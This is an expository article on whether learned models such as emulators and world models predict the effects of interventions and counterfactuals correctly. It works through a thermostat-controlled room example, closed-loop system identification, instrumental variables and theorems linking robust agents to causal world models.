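# Counterfactual and interventional robustness of learned models

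## What does it mean for a learned model to keep causal structure?

A learned model is a model fitted to data that predicts how a system will behave. Climate scientists fit one, called an emulator, to the output of a slow simulator and run it in the simulator's place because it is faster. Roboticists fit one, usually called a world model, to recordings of a robot's movements and let the robot plan with it. Engineers fit them to the logs of furnaces, pumps and power plants. The standard test is how well the model predicts held-out records from the same source as its training data. But users often want to know what will happen if they open a valve, run the plant at another load or expose it to a colder winter. Interventional robustness means answering such questions correctly. Counterfactual robustness means correctly predicting what would have happened in a particular past case had someone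 acted differently.

Good prediction does not guarantee either property. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although adding storks to a country would not increase births. Even a very small physical system can show the same gap between prediction and the effect of an intervention, for two quantities that really are connected.

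### A heated room

A room at temperature T loses heat to the outside, which is at temperature O. A radiator heats the room through a valve with opening v, where 0 is shut and 1 is fully open. The temperature follows the equation

C dT/dt = −k(T − O) + bv

Here C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, k is the rate of heat loss per degree of difference between inside and outside, and b is the radiator's output when the valve is fully open. When the room's temperature has settled, the left side is zero and T = O + (b/k)v. With b/k = 30, this becomes T = O + 30v, so 5 °C outside and a half-open valve give 20 °C inside. With C/k set to three hours, the room covers about 63% of the distance to its new resting temperature in the first three hours after any change.

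A thermostat opens the valve while the room temperature T is below a setpoint S and closes it while T is above S. We can write this as dv/dt = a(S − T), where v is how far the valve is open, kept between 0 and 1.

Together these two rules form a structural causal model: a set of variables, each with a rule that sets it from its direct causes and from disturbances that nobody measures. Schölkopf and colleagues write each rule as

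Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents") and Uᵢ for the disturbance. The rule for one variable is its mechanism. The sign := gives the equation a direction, since the right side sets the left and not the other way round. A causal graph is a drawing of the same information without the formulas. In the room, arrows run from O and v to T, and from S and T to v. The loop between T and v causes no trouble, because each of the two acts on the other's rate of change.

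Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, compare the assignments to lines in a computer program and an intervention to replacing some of those lines. For systems that evolve in time, they give every variable a differential equation and a starting value. Fixing the valve at 0.8 by hand then takes two replacements, v(0) := 0.8 and dv/dt := 0. These remove the thermostat's line and the arrows into v but leave the heat equation unchanged. This intervention is written do(v = 0.8). *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) calls it a hard intervention, because the variable no longer depends on any of its former causes. A soft intervention changes a mechanism without removing it, such as by installing a thermostat that responds more slowly.

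Causal modeling relies on the assumption that changing one mechanism in the world leaves the others unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the principle of independent causal mechanisms and illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature also differ. But the effect of altitude on temperature should be nearly the same in both, because it reflects the same physics. If we instead factor the joint distribution into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, neither factor carries over from one country to the other.

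### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) arranges these levels as a hierarchy, in which a model that can answer questions at the top level can also answer those at the lower levels. Questions at all three levels arise in the heated room.

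In a prediction question, we want to know what to believe about y after observing x, written P(y | x). Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C, the room has settled, and the valve reads 0.8. We can work out the outdoor temperature O from the valve reading: since 20 = O + 24, it is −4 °C outside.

An intervention question is about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, written P(y | do(x)). If it is 5 °C outside and a tenant forces the valve to 0.8, the weather is unaffected and the room warms towards 29 °C. The valve setting had indicated the weather only because the thermostat was adjusting it in response to the cold. That same adjustment can mislead a model that learns about heating from the records of a well-controlled room.

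A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) writes it as P(y_x | x′, y′): the outcome under action x, given that the action was in fact x′ and the outcome y′. To ask such a question about the room, we can add a disturbance U to the right side of the heat equation. Guests and sunshine make U positive, gusts of wind make it negative, and it averages zero. Last Tuesday it was 5 °C outside, someone had fixed the valve at 0.5, and the room settled at 22 °C instead of 20, so the disturbance must have added 2 °C. Had the valve been at 0.3, with the same guests and sunshine, the room would have settled at 5 + 9 + 2 = 16 °C. The interventional answer for an average day at the same outdoor temperature is 14 °C. The counterfactual answer depends on the assumed form of the disturbance, which records alone do not generally determine.

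The border between the second and third kinds is gradual. Schölkopf and colleagues consider probabilities of the form P(A | B, do(C)). The question is purely interventional if B is empty and counterfactual if B contains every disturbance. It falls in between if we know, for example, that guests were due on Tuesday but not how many. Work on world models often uses "counterfactual" more loosely, to mean only "under another action". *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the word for its own tests because they compare actions from a shared history without holding the hidden noise fixed.

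The three questions also require different amounts of knowledge. A statistical model of the records is enough to make predictions while conditions stay the same. A causal graph with a probability for each variable given its parents is enough to predict the effects of interventions. Counterfactuals require the functions and the disturbances themselves, because many combinations of the two produce the same probabilities.

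### Four changes to the room

The room is initially steady at 20 °C, with the thermostat set to 20 °C, the outside at 5 °C and the valve at 0.5. Each row of the table makes one change to this starting state and gives the state in which the room settles.

| Change | Kind | Valve | Room | Heat equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint raised to 23 | Operating point | 0.6 | 23 °C | Intact |
| Valve fixed by hand at 0.8 | Control action | 0.8 | 29 °C | Intact |
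| Outside falls to −10 °C | Boundary condition | 1.0 | 20 °C | Intact |
| Window opened, k doubles | Changed mechanism | 1.0 | 20 °C | Changed |

The operating point is the steady state around which the system runs. Raising the setpoint moves the operating point because the thermostat adjusts the valve in response. This intervention is do(S = 23), which differs from do(T = 23). Setting T directly would mean deleting the heat equation and fixing the room temperature at 23 °C, which no control in the room can do.

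Setting the valve by hand removes the thermostat's rule altogether. A frost changes the outside temperature at the wall, which physicists call a boundary condition, and leaves both rules unchanged. In all three cases the room still gains and loses heat by the same formula with the same constants. Peters and colleagues make the general point that the equation for a variable stays valid under interventions, even large ones, on any of the other variables.

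Opening the window is also formally an intervention, but it changes the heat equation itself by doubling k, which lowers b/k from 30 to 15. The frost and the open window produce the same thermostat readings, a valve at 1.0 and a room at 20 °C. The old equation still gives the correct temperature for the frost, −10 + 30 = 20. But it gives 5 + 30 = 35 for the open window, which is 15 degrees too warm, because each tenth of valve opening now raises the temperature by 1.5 degrees instead of 3.

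Suppose a model forecasts the next change in T from only T, O and v. At 20 °C inside, 5 °C outside and a half-open valve, the true rate of change is zero with the window shut and minus 5 degrees an hour with it open. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the model makes the same forecast and must be wrong in at least one. A window sensor would fix this. So would an hour of recent temperatures, from which the model could infer the new k, provided it had learned in training how different values of k affect the temperature.

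More records from days with the window shut do not help either. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proved a result of this kind for systems of on/off variables. Suppose that some combinations of causes never occur in the records, and that two models fit every record perfectly but disagree about an intervention that produces such a combination. Then any method that learns only from such records, however many there are, has a worst-case error of at least half the largest disagreement between models that fit them.

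The theorem also matters for the three changes that leave the equation intact, because a learned model may not have learned the equation everywhere. If the records include no outside temperature below 0 °C and no valve setting above 0.7, the model has to extrapolate to predict what happens in the frost. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that when interventions push the inputs beyond the range of the training data, success requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. For the room, it would be enough to assume that heat loss is proportional to T − O.

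A real change can alter more than one equation. In Peters and colleagues' predator-prey example, changing the prey's birth rate alters only the prey's equation, but changing the predation rate alters both species' equations. Similarly, opening a door between two heated rooms would change the heat equation of each room.

### The target: right effects under a declared set of interventions

No model of the room can stay accurate under every change, so we have to specify which changes it should handle. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a complete causal model needs both a list of assignments and the set of interventions it allows. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, include the same requirement in their definition of robustness in machine learning. They call a target robust to a modifier if interventions on the modifier within a stated domain change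 the target by no more than a stated tolerance.

What should stay stable in the case of the room? Certainly not the predicted temperature, which has to move when the valve moves, and by the right amount. The thing to hold steady is the accuracy of the predicted effect, where an effect is the difference between the outcomes under two actions or settings from the same start. For an outcome Y, a starting state s and two interventions i and j, the true effect is

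Δ(i, j; s) = E[Y | s, do(j)] − E[Y | s, do(i)]

with E the average over disturbances. Write Δ̂ for the effect that the model predicts. The model is interventionally robust over a set of interventions I, with tolerance ε, if |Δ̂(i, j; s) − Δ(i, j; s)| ≤ ε for every i and j in I and every declared start s.

For the room, the set I might contain all setpoints from 16 to 24, all valve positions and all outdoor temperatures from −15 to 25 °C, with the window shut, and ε might be half a degree. We also need to specify when the outcome is measured. Opening the valve from 0.5 to 0.6 warms the room by 3(1 − e^(−h/3)) degrees after h hours, which is 1.9 degrees after three hours and eventually approaches 3 degrees.

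A model that predicts temperatures one degree too high everywhere passes this test. It can be used to choose between valve positions, but not to guarantee that the pipes won't freeze. Predicting outcomes accurately is a stricter requirement. If every predicted outcome is within ε/2 of the truth, every predicted effect is within ε, but the converse does not hold. The definition also doesn't require the model to contain a causal graph, so a plain neural network can satisfy it. A model with the correct graph can still fail if its estimate of k is poor.

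Researchers differ on how to combine errors across interventions. Christiansen and colleagues look for the predictor with the smallest error under the worst intervention in the set. Khanzadeh and colleagues define interventional risk as the share of admissible interventions on which a model gives the wrong answer, counting each equally. They trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three digits in which ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures, but when the experimenters edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from labels based on the digits' shape 26% of the time. This kind of average suits comparing models. The worst case is a better guide for a heating system that must get through one hard frost, because a single bad answer can have little effect on an average over a thousand mild days.

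World models show why the test has to be about effects. Most accept an action as an input, but *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model is controllable only if it also responds correctly to that action. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, warns that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for control. Yu and colleagues want developers to state which policies and outcomes they vouch for, and *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) treats fidelity as relative to a task, a time horizon and a range of interventions.

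### Noise, adversaries and arbitrary shift

In machine learning, robustness usually means that small errors in a model's input barely change its output. A model is robust to noise if its forecast barely changes when the thermometer reads 20.3 instead of 20. It is robust to adversarial inputs if the forecast also withstands small errors chosen to do the most damage, typically from within a ball of fixed radius around the true input. In both cases the room has not changed, so the model should give the same forecast as it would without the error. Robustness to interventions is different because an intervention changes the right answer, sometimes by a lot. A model that ignored the valve would be unaffected by any tampering with the valve signal, but it would be useless for controlling the heating.

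The word "intervention" can hide this difference. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing agents that learn by trial and error, uses it for random signal errors, for perturbations computed to defeat the agent, and for changes to physical parameters such as gravity or friction. Only the changes to physical parameters correspond to a change in k. However, the library does require users to specify where each change enters, what it perturbs and how large it is, which is most of what declaring a set of interventions involves.

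Christiansen and colleagues note that no model can be robust to arbitrary shifts in the data, because nothing can generalize if the test distribution may be anything. The common remedy is to protect against all distributions within some distance of the training data. They instead describe the permitted changes as interventions, partly because a model can then do well on data that is far from the training data by any ordinary measure of distance.

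In the room, the distance between old and new records gives the wrong ranking of how much the heat equation has changed. Opening the window slightly changes the equation by raising k by 5%, but the thermostat still holds 20 °C and the valve only moves from 0.5 to 0.525, so the new records look almost like the old ones. Forcing the valve to 0.8 warms the room toward 29 °C, perhaps warmer than it has ever been, without changing the equation.

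## Why can an accurate predictor be wrong about the effect of an action?

A thermostat opens the valve when a room is cold, so records of a heated room pair open valves with low temperatures. A model fitted to these records can predict the temperature accurately from the valve position and still wrongly imply that opening the valve cools the room. This happens because of feedback, in which a system's output helps set its input. Engineers call data recorded under feedback "closed-loop data", and it is often all they have. In *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping University, Enqvist gives the usual reasons: some systems are unstable without a controller, switching the controller off to collect data can cost too much, and some systems have inherent feedback.

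### A perfect fit with the wrong sign

The thermostat in the previous section kept adjusting the valve until the room reached its setpoint. A proportional thermostat is simpler and opens the valve in proportion to the gap between setpoint and room temperature. Suppose its rule is

v = 0.1(20 − T)

and the room is the same as before, so that T = O + 30v once the temperature has settled. Putting the two equations together gives T = 15 + O/4. Three days of different weather then leave these records:

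| Outside (O) | Valve (v) | Room (T) |
|---|---|---|
| −8 °C | 0.7 | 13 °C |
| 0 °C | 0.5 | 15 °C |
| 8 °C | 0.3 | 17 °C |

All three days lie on the line T = 20 − 10v. A regression of temperature on valve position fits them without error and will keep predicting perfectly as long as the thermostat controls the valve. But its slope implies that opening the valve fully cools the room by 10 degrees, when doing so actually warms it by 30. If it is 8 °C outside and a tenant sets the valve to 0.7 by hand, the regression predicts 13 °C, but the room warms to 8 + 21 = 29 °C.

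The fitted line is the thermostat's rule, solved for T. Its slope is minus one divided by the thermostat's gain of 0.1, so it contains no information about the radiator. A thermostat with a gain of 0.2 would produce a slope of −5 in the same room. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) describes the general case, in which methods based on correlations between input and output, applied directly to a simple feedback loop, return the inverse of the controller.

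We can also split the slope into the true effect and an error. Since T = O + 30v, the regression slope equals

30 + Cov(O, v)/Var(v) = 30 − 40 = −10

The second term is confounding, the error that arises when something else affects both the input and the outcome. Here cold weather lowers the room temperature and also causes the thermostat to open the valve.

An obvious remedy is to give the model the outdoor temperature as a second input. With these records it does not help, because the valve position is an exact function of the weather, v = 0.5 − O/40. Every model of the form

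T = 15 + O/4 + β(v − 0.5 + O/40)

fits perfectly, whatever the value of β, because the bracket is always zero. Choosing β = 30 gives the true equation and β = −10 gives the misleading regression. With β = 0, the valve has no effect at all. Further days of weather only add points to the same line, much as more simulations do not help a climate emulator if greenhouse gases and other influences rise together in all of them. A fact from physics would help. If we know that heat loss depends on the difference T − O, then the coefficient of O in the settled room must be 1, and only β = 30 satisfies that.

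Better control makes the records even less informative. The thermostat of the previous section holds the room at 20 °C in all weathers, so a regression on its settled records gives a slope of zero. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, prove that in linear systems, a measurement that such a controller regulates equals its setpoint in the long run and carries no information about the system or its disturbances. They recommend looking instead at the control effort, which in the room is the valve position.

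### The setpoint as an instrument

If someone raises the setpoint of the running proportional thermostat from 20 to 24 °C while it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C instead of 15 °C and the valve at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Dividing the 3-degree rise by the valve's change of 0.1 gives 30, the correct effect, although nobody overrode the thermostat.

Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrumental variable, or instrument. *Instrumental Variables in Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives the conditions: the instrument must affect the input, must be independent of the hidden disturbances, and may affect the outcome only through the input. With many setpoint changes, the estimate is

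Cov(T, S)/Cov(v, S)

where S is the setpoint. This works even if nobody recorded the weather.

The independence condition fails if the tenant turns up the thermostat because it is getting colder. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls from 0 to −4 °C as the setpoint rises from 20 to 24. The room then settles at 17 °C with the valve at 0.7, and the ratio is 2/0.2 = 10 instead of 30. The last condition fails if the tenant also draws thick curtains whenever the setpoint goes up, because the setpoint then affects the room's temperature through the curtains as well as the valve.

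Varying the setpoint is not enough if the analyst then ignores it. When setpoint and weather vary independently, an ordinary regression of T on v has the slope

(30 Var(S) − 10 Var(O)) / (Var(S) + Var(O))

This is a weighted average of the radiator's effect and the inverted thermostat rule. If the two variances are equal, the slope is 10, which has the right sign but is a third of the right size. Adding the outdoor temperature to the regression now removes the bias, since the valve no longer depends on the weather alone. But any unrecorded disturbance, such as guests or sunshine, brings the bias back. The instrument avoids this bias as long as those disturbances are unrelated to the setpoint.

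The timing of the measurements also matters, because rooms store heat. When the setpoint jumps to 24 °C, the valve immediately opens to 0.9 and then gradually closes as the room warms. After 45 minutes, the temperature has risen by 1.9 degrees and the valve is 0.21 further open than at the start, so the ratio of temperature rise to added valve opening is only 9, compared with 28 after three hours. *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022) addresses this problem for data in which past values affect present ones, using causal graphs to determine which earlier values can serve as instruments and which must be corrected for.

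*Instrumental Variables in Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* adds that dividing a continuous process into time steps can itself make the assumptions about the instrument false. One of its examples is the body's regulation of blood sugar, where insulin given from outside can serve as the instrument for estimating how sensitive a patient is to insulin. In continuous time, a single instrument can identify several effects at once, because the way the response changes over time provides extra information.

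### What an experiment leaves open

Engineers use the notion of persistent excitation to specify how much an input has to vary. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) uses a version in which a single input signal is persistently exciting of order r if no weighted sum of the signal and its first r − 1 derivatives, with fixed weights that are not all zero, stays at zero throughout the experiment. A nonzero constant signal reaches only order 1, because its first derivative is zero. A sine wave reaches order 2, because its second derivative is a multiple of the wave itself. Adding a sine wave of another frequency raises the order by two.

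Some parts of a system may have no effect on the recorded data, even when the inputs vary widely. For example, two identical rooms might share a wall and have radiators fed equally by one valve. If the rooms start at the same temperature, their temperatures stay equal however anyone moves the valve. No heat crosses the wall, so the records contain no information about how well it conducts. If a tenant then shuts off one radiator, how cold that room gets depends on the wall, and two models that fit the records equally well can predict very different temperatures.

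Ulusarslan and colleagues work out exactly what such an experiment determines for linear systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the n state variables (the two room temperatures), u lists the inputs, A describes how the states affect one another and B how the inputs act on them. For an experiment that starts from the state x₀, they define the visible subspace as

V(x₀) = span{x₀, B, Ax₀, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹x₀, Aⁿ⁻¹B}

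It contains the direction of the starting state, the directions in which the inputs push the system, and every direction in which the system's own dynamics then move it. For the two rooms, it contains only the states in which both temperatures are equal.

The system cannot leave this subspace during the experiment. If the input is persistently exciting of order k + 1, where k is the dimension of the subspace, then all linear systems that reproduce the record share the same B and the same dynamics inside the subspace. The data don't constrain the dynamics outside it, so A has n(n − k) free parameters, or two for the pair of rooms. Running the experiment longer or varying the input more through the same valve doesn't reduce this number. Giving each radiator its own valve would reduce it, and so would starting one room warmer than the other, because the way their temperatures converge reveals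 the heat flow through the wall.

A fixed thermostat causes a problem even inside the visible subspace. Ulusarslan and colleagues require the state and the input to vary in linearly independent ways over the record, but a proportional thermostat with a constant setpoint makes the valve position a linear function of the temperature.

Simulations by Ulusarslan and colleagues suggest that such gaps are common when few variables affect one another directly. In randomly generated sparse systems, a single experiment with a rich enough input could identify the whole system in 27% of cases when about a quarter of the entries in the starting state were nonzero, and in all cases when every entry was nonzero. The researchers also tested four fitting methods on 270 simulated experiments with ten state variables. Without noise, three methods recovered the visible dynamics almost exactly, but their errors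 for the whole system stayed well above zero. The fourth, a model trained by gradient descent in the style of neural differential equations, did not fully recover even the visible dynamics, which the researchers attributed to training difficulties.

A fitting method often returns one of many possible answers without indicating that others exist, so a low training error is no evidence that the invisible part is correct. The result resembles the theorem of Khanzadeh and colleagues for on/off variables, but it also identifies the part of the model that users can trust. It assumes that the system is linear and that every state variable is measured. The trustworthy part is smaller for a flexible neural network, because a nonlinear model can also go wrong at states inside the visible subspace that the system never visited.

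### A noisy loop as a hidden common cause

So far the disturbances have come from outside the loop. Desai and colleagues study what happens when noise arises inside a fast feedback loop and someone observes the loop from a slower layer. For example, a building's heating supervisor may read valve positions while the room controls are moving the valves.

If only long-run averages matter, the supervisor can replace each room's loop with its heat balance, which gives the valve opening for any outdoor temperature and setpoint. Desai and colleagues call this replacement "condensation". It requires the loop to have a unique resting state and ignores fluctuations around that state. Wind and sensor errors constantly disturb the loop. Because the valve and the temperature respond to each other, they fluctuate together. To an observer who sees only the readings, the loop acts as a hidden common cause,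 which Desai and colleagues mark in the causal graph with a two-headed arrow between the affected readings.

For a stable linear loop, they calculate the strength of that arrow from the covariance matrix P of the fluctuations, which solves

AP + PAᵀ + QQᵀ = 0

where A again describes how the states affect one another and Q describes how the noise enters. One of their examples is a loop of two variables:

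dx₁/dt = −x₁ − 2x₂ + noise
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂ + noise

Holding x₁ one unit higher makes x₂ settle one unit higher, so the true effect of x₁ on x₂ is +1. In records of the undisturbed loop, however, the variance of x₁ is 0.667 and its covariance with x₂ is −0.083. A regression of x₂ on x₁ therefore has a slope of −0.125, again with the wrong sign. When Desai and colleagues added a slowly varying random signal to x₁, the regression slope rose only to 0.035. Using the same signal as an instrument gave an estimate of 0.990, which is 1% too low because x₂ lags slightly behind the moving signal.

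The size of this confounding depends on the loop's dynamics and can change even when the loop's average resting point does not. When Desai and colleagues weakened the damping in their two-variable loop from 1 to 0.01, the variance of x₁ grew from 0.667 to 75, while the predicted resting state changed only smoothly. Two loops with the same rate of decay can differ fiftyfold in variance if one of them amplifies disturbances, so a faster loop is not necessarily safer. In a twelve-variable model of a power converter on a weak grid, estimates of admittance (the current that flows per volt) made from normal operation were biased by 30 to 60%.

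Interventions also differ in how they affect the fluctuations. Changing a slow variable, such as the setpoint, shifts the average but leaves the fluctuations unchanged. Fixing a variable inside the loop, such as the valve, creates a different loop, which may be unstable even if the original was stable. These results hold for linear systems with white noise, which is uncorrelated from one moment to the next. For nonlinear systems, they apply only to small fluctuations around one operating point.

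### Learning while the controller runs

Control engineers have studied these problems for half a century as closed-loop identification. Gustavsson and colleagues showed that the ambiguity in the room example also occurs in systems that evolve over time. In their example, the output follows y(t) = −a y(t−1) + b u(t−1) + e(t), where e is noise, and a proportional controller sets u(t) = g y(t). The estimates a + γg and b + γ fit the data equally well for every number γ. Knowing a would resolve the ambiguity, but knowing the controller's gain g does not.

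They also proved that, for linear systems with a delay somewhere in the loop, the ambiguity disappears if an independent, persistently exciting signal is added to every input, or if the experiment switches between different controllers. Two controllers are enough if the system has as many inputs as outputs. In the room, raising the thermostat's gain from 0.1 to 0.3 on a 0 °C day moves the temperature from 15 to 18 °C and the valve from 0.5 to 0.6, so the ratio is again 30. With a single fixed, linear, noise-free controller and no added signal, success depends on knowing the true order of the system, and nobody can tell from the records afterwards whether the model is right.

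If the data contain enough variation, one of several ways to use them is direct identification, which fits a model from input to output and ignores the controller. Enqvist explains that this method can still converge to the true system, and with the lowest variance, if the model describes both the system and the noise correctly. In his example, which uses 10,000 samples from a simple system under control, a model with the right equation for the system but a simplified description of the noise is biased, while a model with the right form for both is accurate. The simplified description would not have caused bias in an open-loop experiment.

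Indirect identification measures the response to the setpoint, then uses a description of the controller to calculate the effect of the action. In the room, raising the setpoint by one degree raises the temperature by 0.75 degrees, leaving a gap of 0.25 degrees. A thermostat with a gain of 0.1 therefore opens the valve by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the estimated effect of the valve on temperature is 0.75/0.025 = 30. This method can work with a poor description of the noise but requires an accurate description of the controller. If an engineer believes the gain is 0.12, the estimate drops to 25. Joint identification avoids this dependence by measuring how both the valve and the temperature respond to the setpoint. In the room, this amounts to using the setpoint as an instrument. Enqvist notes that both methods usually give noisier estimates than a correctly specified direct fit.

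Feedback can even make an experiment more informative. Gustavsson and colleagues studied a first-order system whose output may vary only within a limit. They found that the most informative experiment keeps a tight controller running and adds white noise to its commands. Except in a special case, no open-loop input could be as informative.

Neural networks have recently brought the indirect approach to nonlinear systems. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, build the model from a trainable stable network S and a copy of the known controller K:

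ŷ = S(u − K(ŷ))

where u is the input and ŷ the predicted output. They prove that, if the controller meets certain stability conditions, it will stabilize every model of this form, and that every system it can stabilize has such a form. The network learns to predict the output from the added test signal, which is independent of the noise, instead of from the recorded input, which is not.

Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues tested an extended version in simulation in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026). They trained each method 40 times on a system that is unstable without its controller. In 25% of runs, a standard direct network produced a model that the controller failed to stabilize, while their own method never did. The direct methods also produced stable models, which missed the system's instability.

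They used a simulated robot moving in a plane to separate the effects of a weak test signal from those of noise. They scored predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. With noise-free data but a weak test signal, a direct version of their method predicted well while the controller was running but scored −28 once the controller was removed. Stronger test signals closed the gap. They then kept the test signal fixed and increased measurement noise that was correlated over time. Without the controller, the direct version's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0, while the indirect version's fell from 86.7 to 60.9.

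The method is guaranteed to converge to the truth only for linear systems. In nonlinear systems some bias remains, and Meroi and colleagues estimate that it grows with the square of the noise. Their method also needs an exact copy of the controller and a test signal that is independent of the disturbances. Old logs from a plant where operators adjusted the setpoints in response to trouble may contain neither.

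## Must a model be causal to stay reliable under interventions?

A neural network with no explicit causal graph can be robust to interventions if it predicts their effects correctly. But Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a network that is robust to a large enough set of interventions must have learned the causal structure in some form. Their theorem is about agents, which are systems that make decisions. It also applies to predictive models because a prediction can be treated as a decision scored by its accuracy.

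The idea that good control requires a model is older. The "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is often taken to prove it. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. For example, the position of a valve stuck half open is a deterministic function of the room's temperature, because it is the same at every temperature.

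### Regret and the theorem

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a set of variables, each with finitely many values, connected by a causal graph without loops. The agent sees some of these variables, makes one decision, and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it sees to what it decides. Its regret is the average payoff it loses by not following the best policy:

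δ = E[payoff | best policy] − E[payoff | agent's policy]

An agent that earns 0.55 on average where 0.60 was possible has a regret of 0.05.

The agent must keep its regret below a fixed bound under every "local" intervention on the environment. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing it, shifting it by a constant or flipping it from 0 to 1. Mixtures of these are also allowed, such as fixing a variable with probability q and otherwise leaving it alone. Other interventions are excluded because defining them requires some knowledge of the causal graph, which would assume part of what is to be shown. For example, an intervention that makes Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X.

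The theorem has several other conditions. The decision must not affect any other variable that influences the payoff. No single policy can be best for every distribution of the environment, since an agent could then follow it without learning anything. The list of variables must include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them. The agent is told which intervention has taken place, and anyone extracting the causal model from its choices must know the payoff function.

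Under these conditions, the choices of an agent with zero regret determine the complete causal graph upstream of the payoff, including all its probabilities. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require fine tuning, as when X changes only the spread of Y and the payoff depends only on Y's average. If the agent has some regret δ, its choices still determine an approximate model, and for small δ the largest error in any probability grows in proportion to δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model with slightly wrong probabilities is enough to find policies with proportionally small regret.

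Low regret is a weaker requirement than accurate prediction of effects. If a model predicts the difference in average payoff between any two actions to within ε, the action it ranks highest falls at most ε short of the best average payoff. If it only predicts each action's payoff to within ε, the shortfall can reach 2ε, because the model may overestimate the chosen action's payoff and underestimate the best one's. Choosing actions with a model that predicts effects well under all these interventions therefore gives the low regret that the theorem assumes.

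### Reading a probability off a choice

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose action A pays 1 if X = 1 and nothing otherwise, while action B always pays 0.3. We want to know p, the probability that X = 1 when nobody intervenes, but we can see only the agent's choices. We tell the agent that an intervention will force X to 0 with probability q. Action A is then worth p(1 − q) on average, so an optimal agent prefers A when q is small and B when q is large. If it switches at q = 0.5, the two actions must be worth the same there, which gives

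p = 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The same method reveals causes further upstream. Let W be another variable with values 0 and 1. Suppose the agent switches at q = 0.5 when we fix W at 0, and at q = 0.625 when we fix W at 1. The probability that X = 1 is therefore 0.6 in the first case and 0.3/0.375 = 0.8 in the second, so W affects X. If X caused W instead, fixing W would not move the switching point, even though records of the two variables might look the same whichever one was the cause. If the agent switches at q = 0.571 when we don't fix W, the overall probability that X = 1 is 0.7, halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, so W must equal 1 half the time. The full proof repeats this step backwards along each path that leads to the payoff, while fixing the remaining variables so that an indirect cause is not mistaken for a direct one.

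Tolerated regret blurs these estimates. An agent that may lose up to 0.03 can choose either action whenever their values differ by no more than that. With p = 0.6, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55. An observer who sees a switch at 0.5 and knows only the regret bound can conclude that

(0.3 − 0.03)/0.5 ≤ p ≤ (0.3 + 0.03)/0.5

or that p lies between 0.54 and 0.66. Halving the permitted regret halves this interval. At the other extreme, an agent that always chooses B never loses more than 0.3 when p = 0.6. With a bound that loose, the agent may never switch at all.

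The method misses weak causal links first. For the switch at 0.625, the same calculation puts the probability between 0.72 and 0.88. This interval does not overlap with 0.54 to 0.66, so the arrow from W to X is certain. If W raised the probability only from 0.60 to 0.62, the intervals would overlap and the observer would have to leave the arrow out. Richens and Everitt show that the recovered graph can miss weak arrows but never contains false ones. They also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. Even when agents had fairly high regret, it recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing.

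### Decisions that change the system

Choosing A or B doesn't affect X, whereas a thermostat's decision moves the valve, which changes the temperature, which determines the payoff. The 2024 theorem excludes cases like the thermostat's, and Richens and Everitt acknowledge that this rules out most tasks in control and reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error). An emulator's forecast doesn't alter the system it describes, so the theorem applies to emulators if we divide their variables into finitely many values and split feedback loops into time steps. Richens and Everitt thought the exclusion mainly simplified the proof and expected that others could remove it.

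Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for decisions that do affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), shows what such an extension can require. It assumes that the agent is optimal and that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. In one example, an agent runs a sprinkler and earns a reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using water. The observer can learn from the agent's choices how the chance of rain depends on the month, but must already know how the sprinkler and rain wet the grass. That includes the effect of the agent's action, which is usually what an engineer most wants to know.

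The requirement is weaker for processes that run in time steps. The observer then needs to know only an action's effects within the same step, and can recover its effects on the next step. For example, if moving the valve changes the room's temperature only from the next reading onwards, the observer can infer the radiator's effect from the agent's choices.

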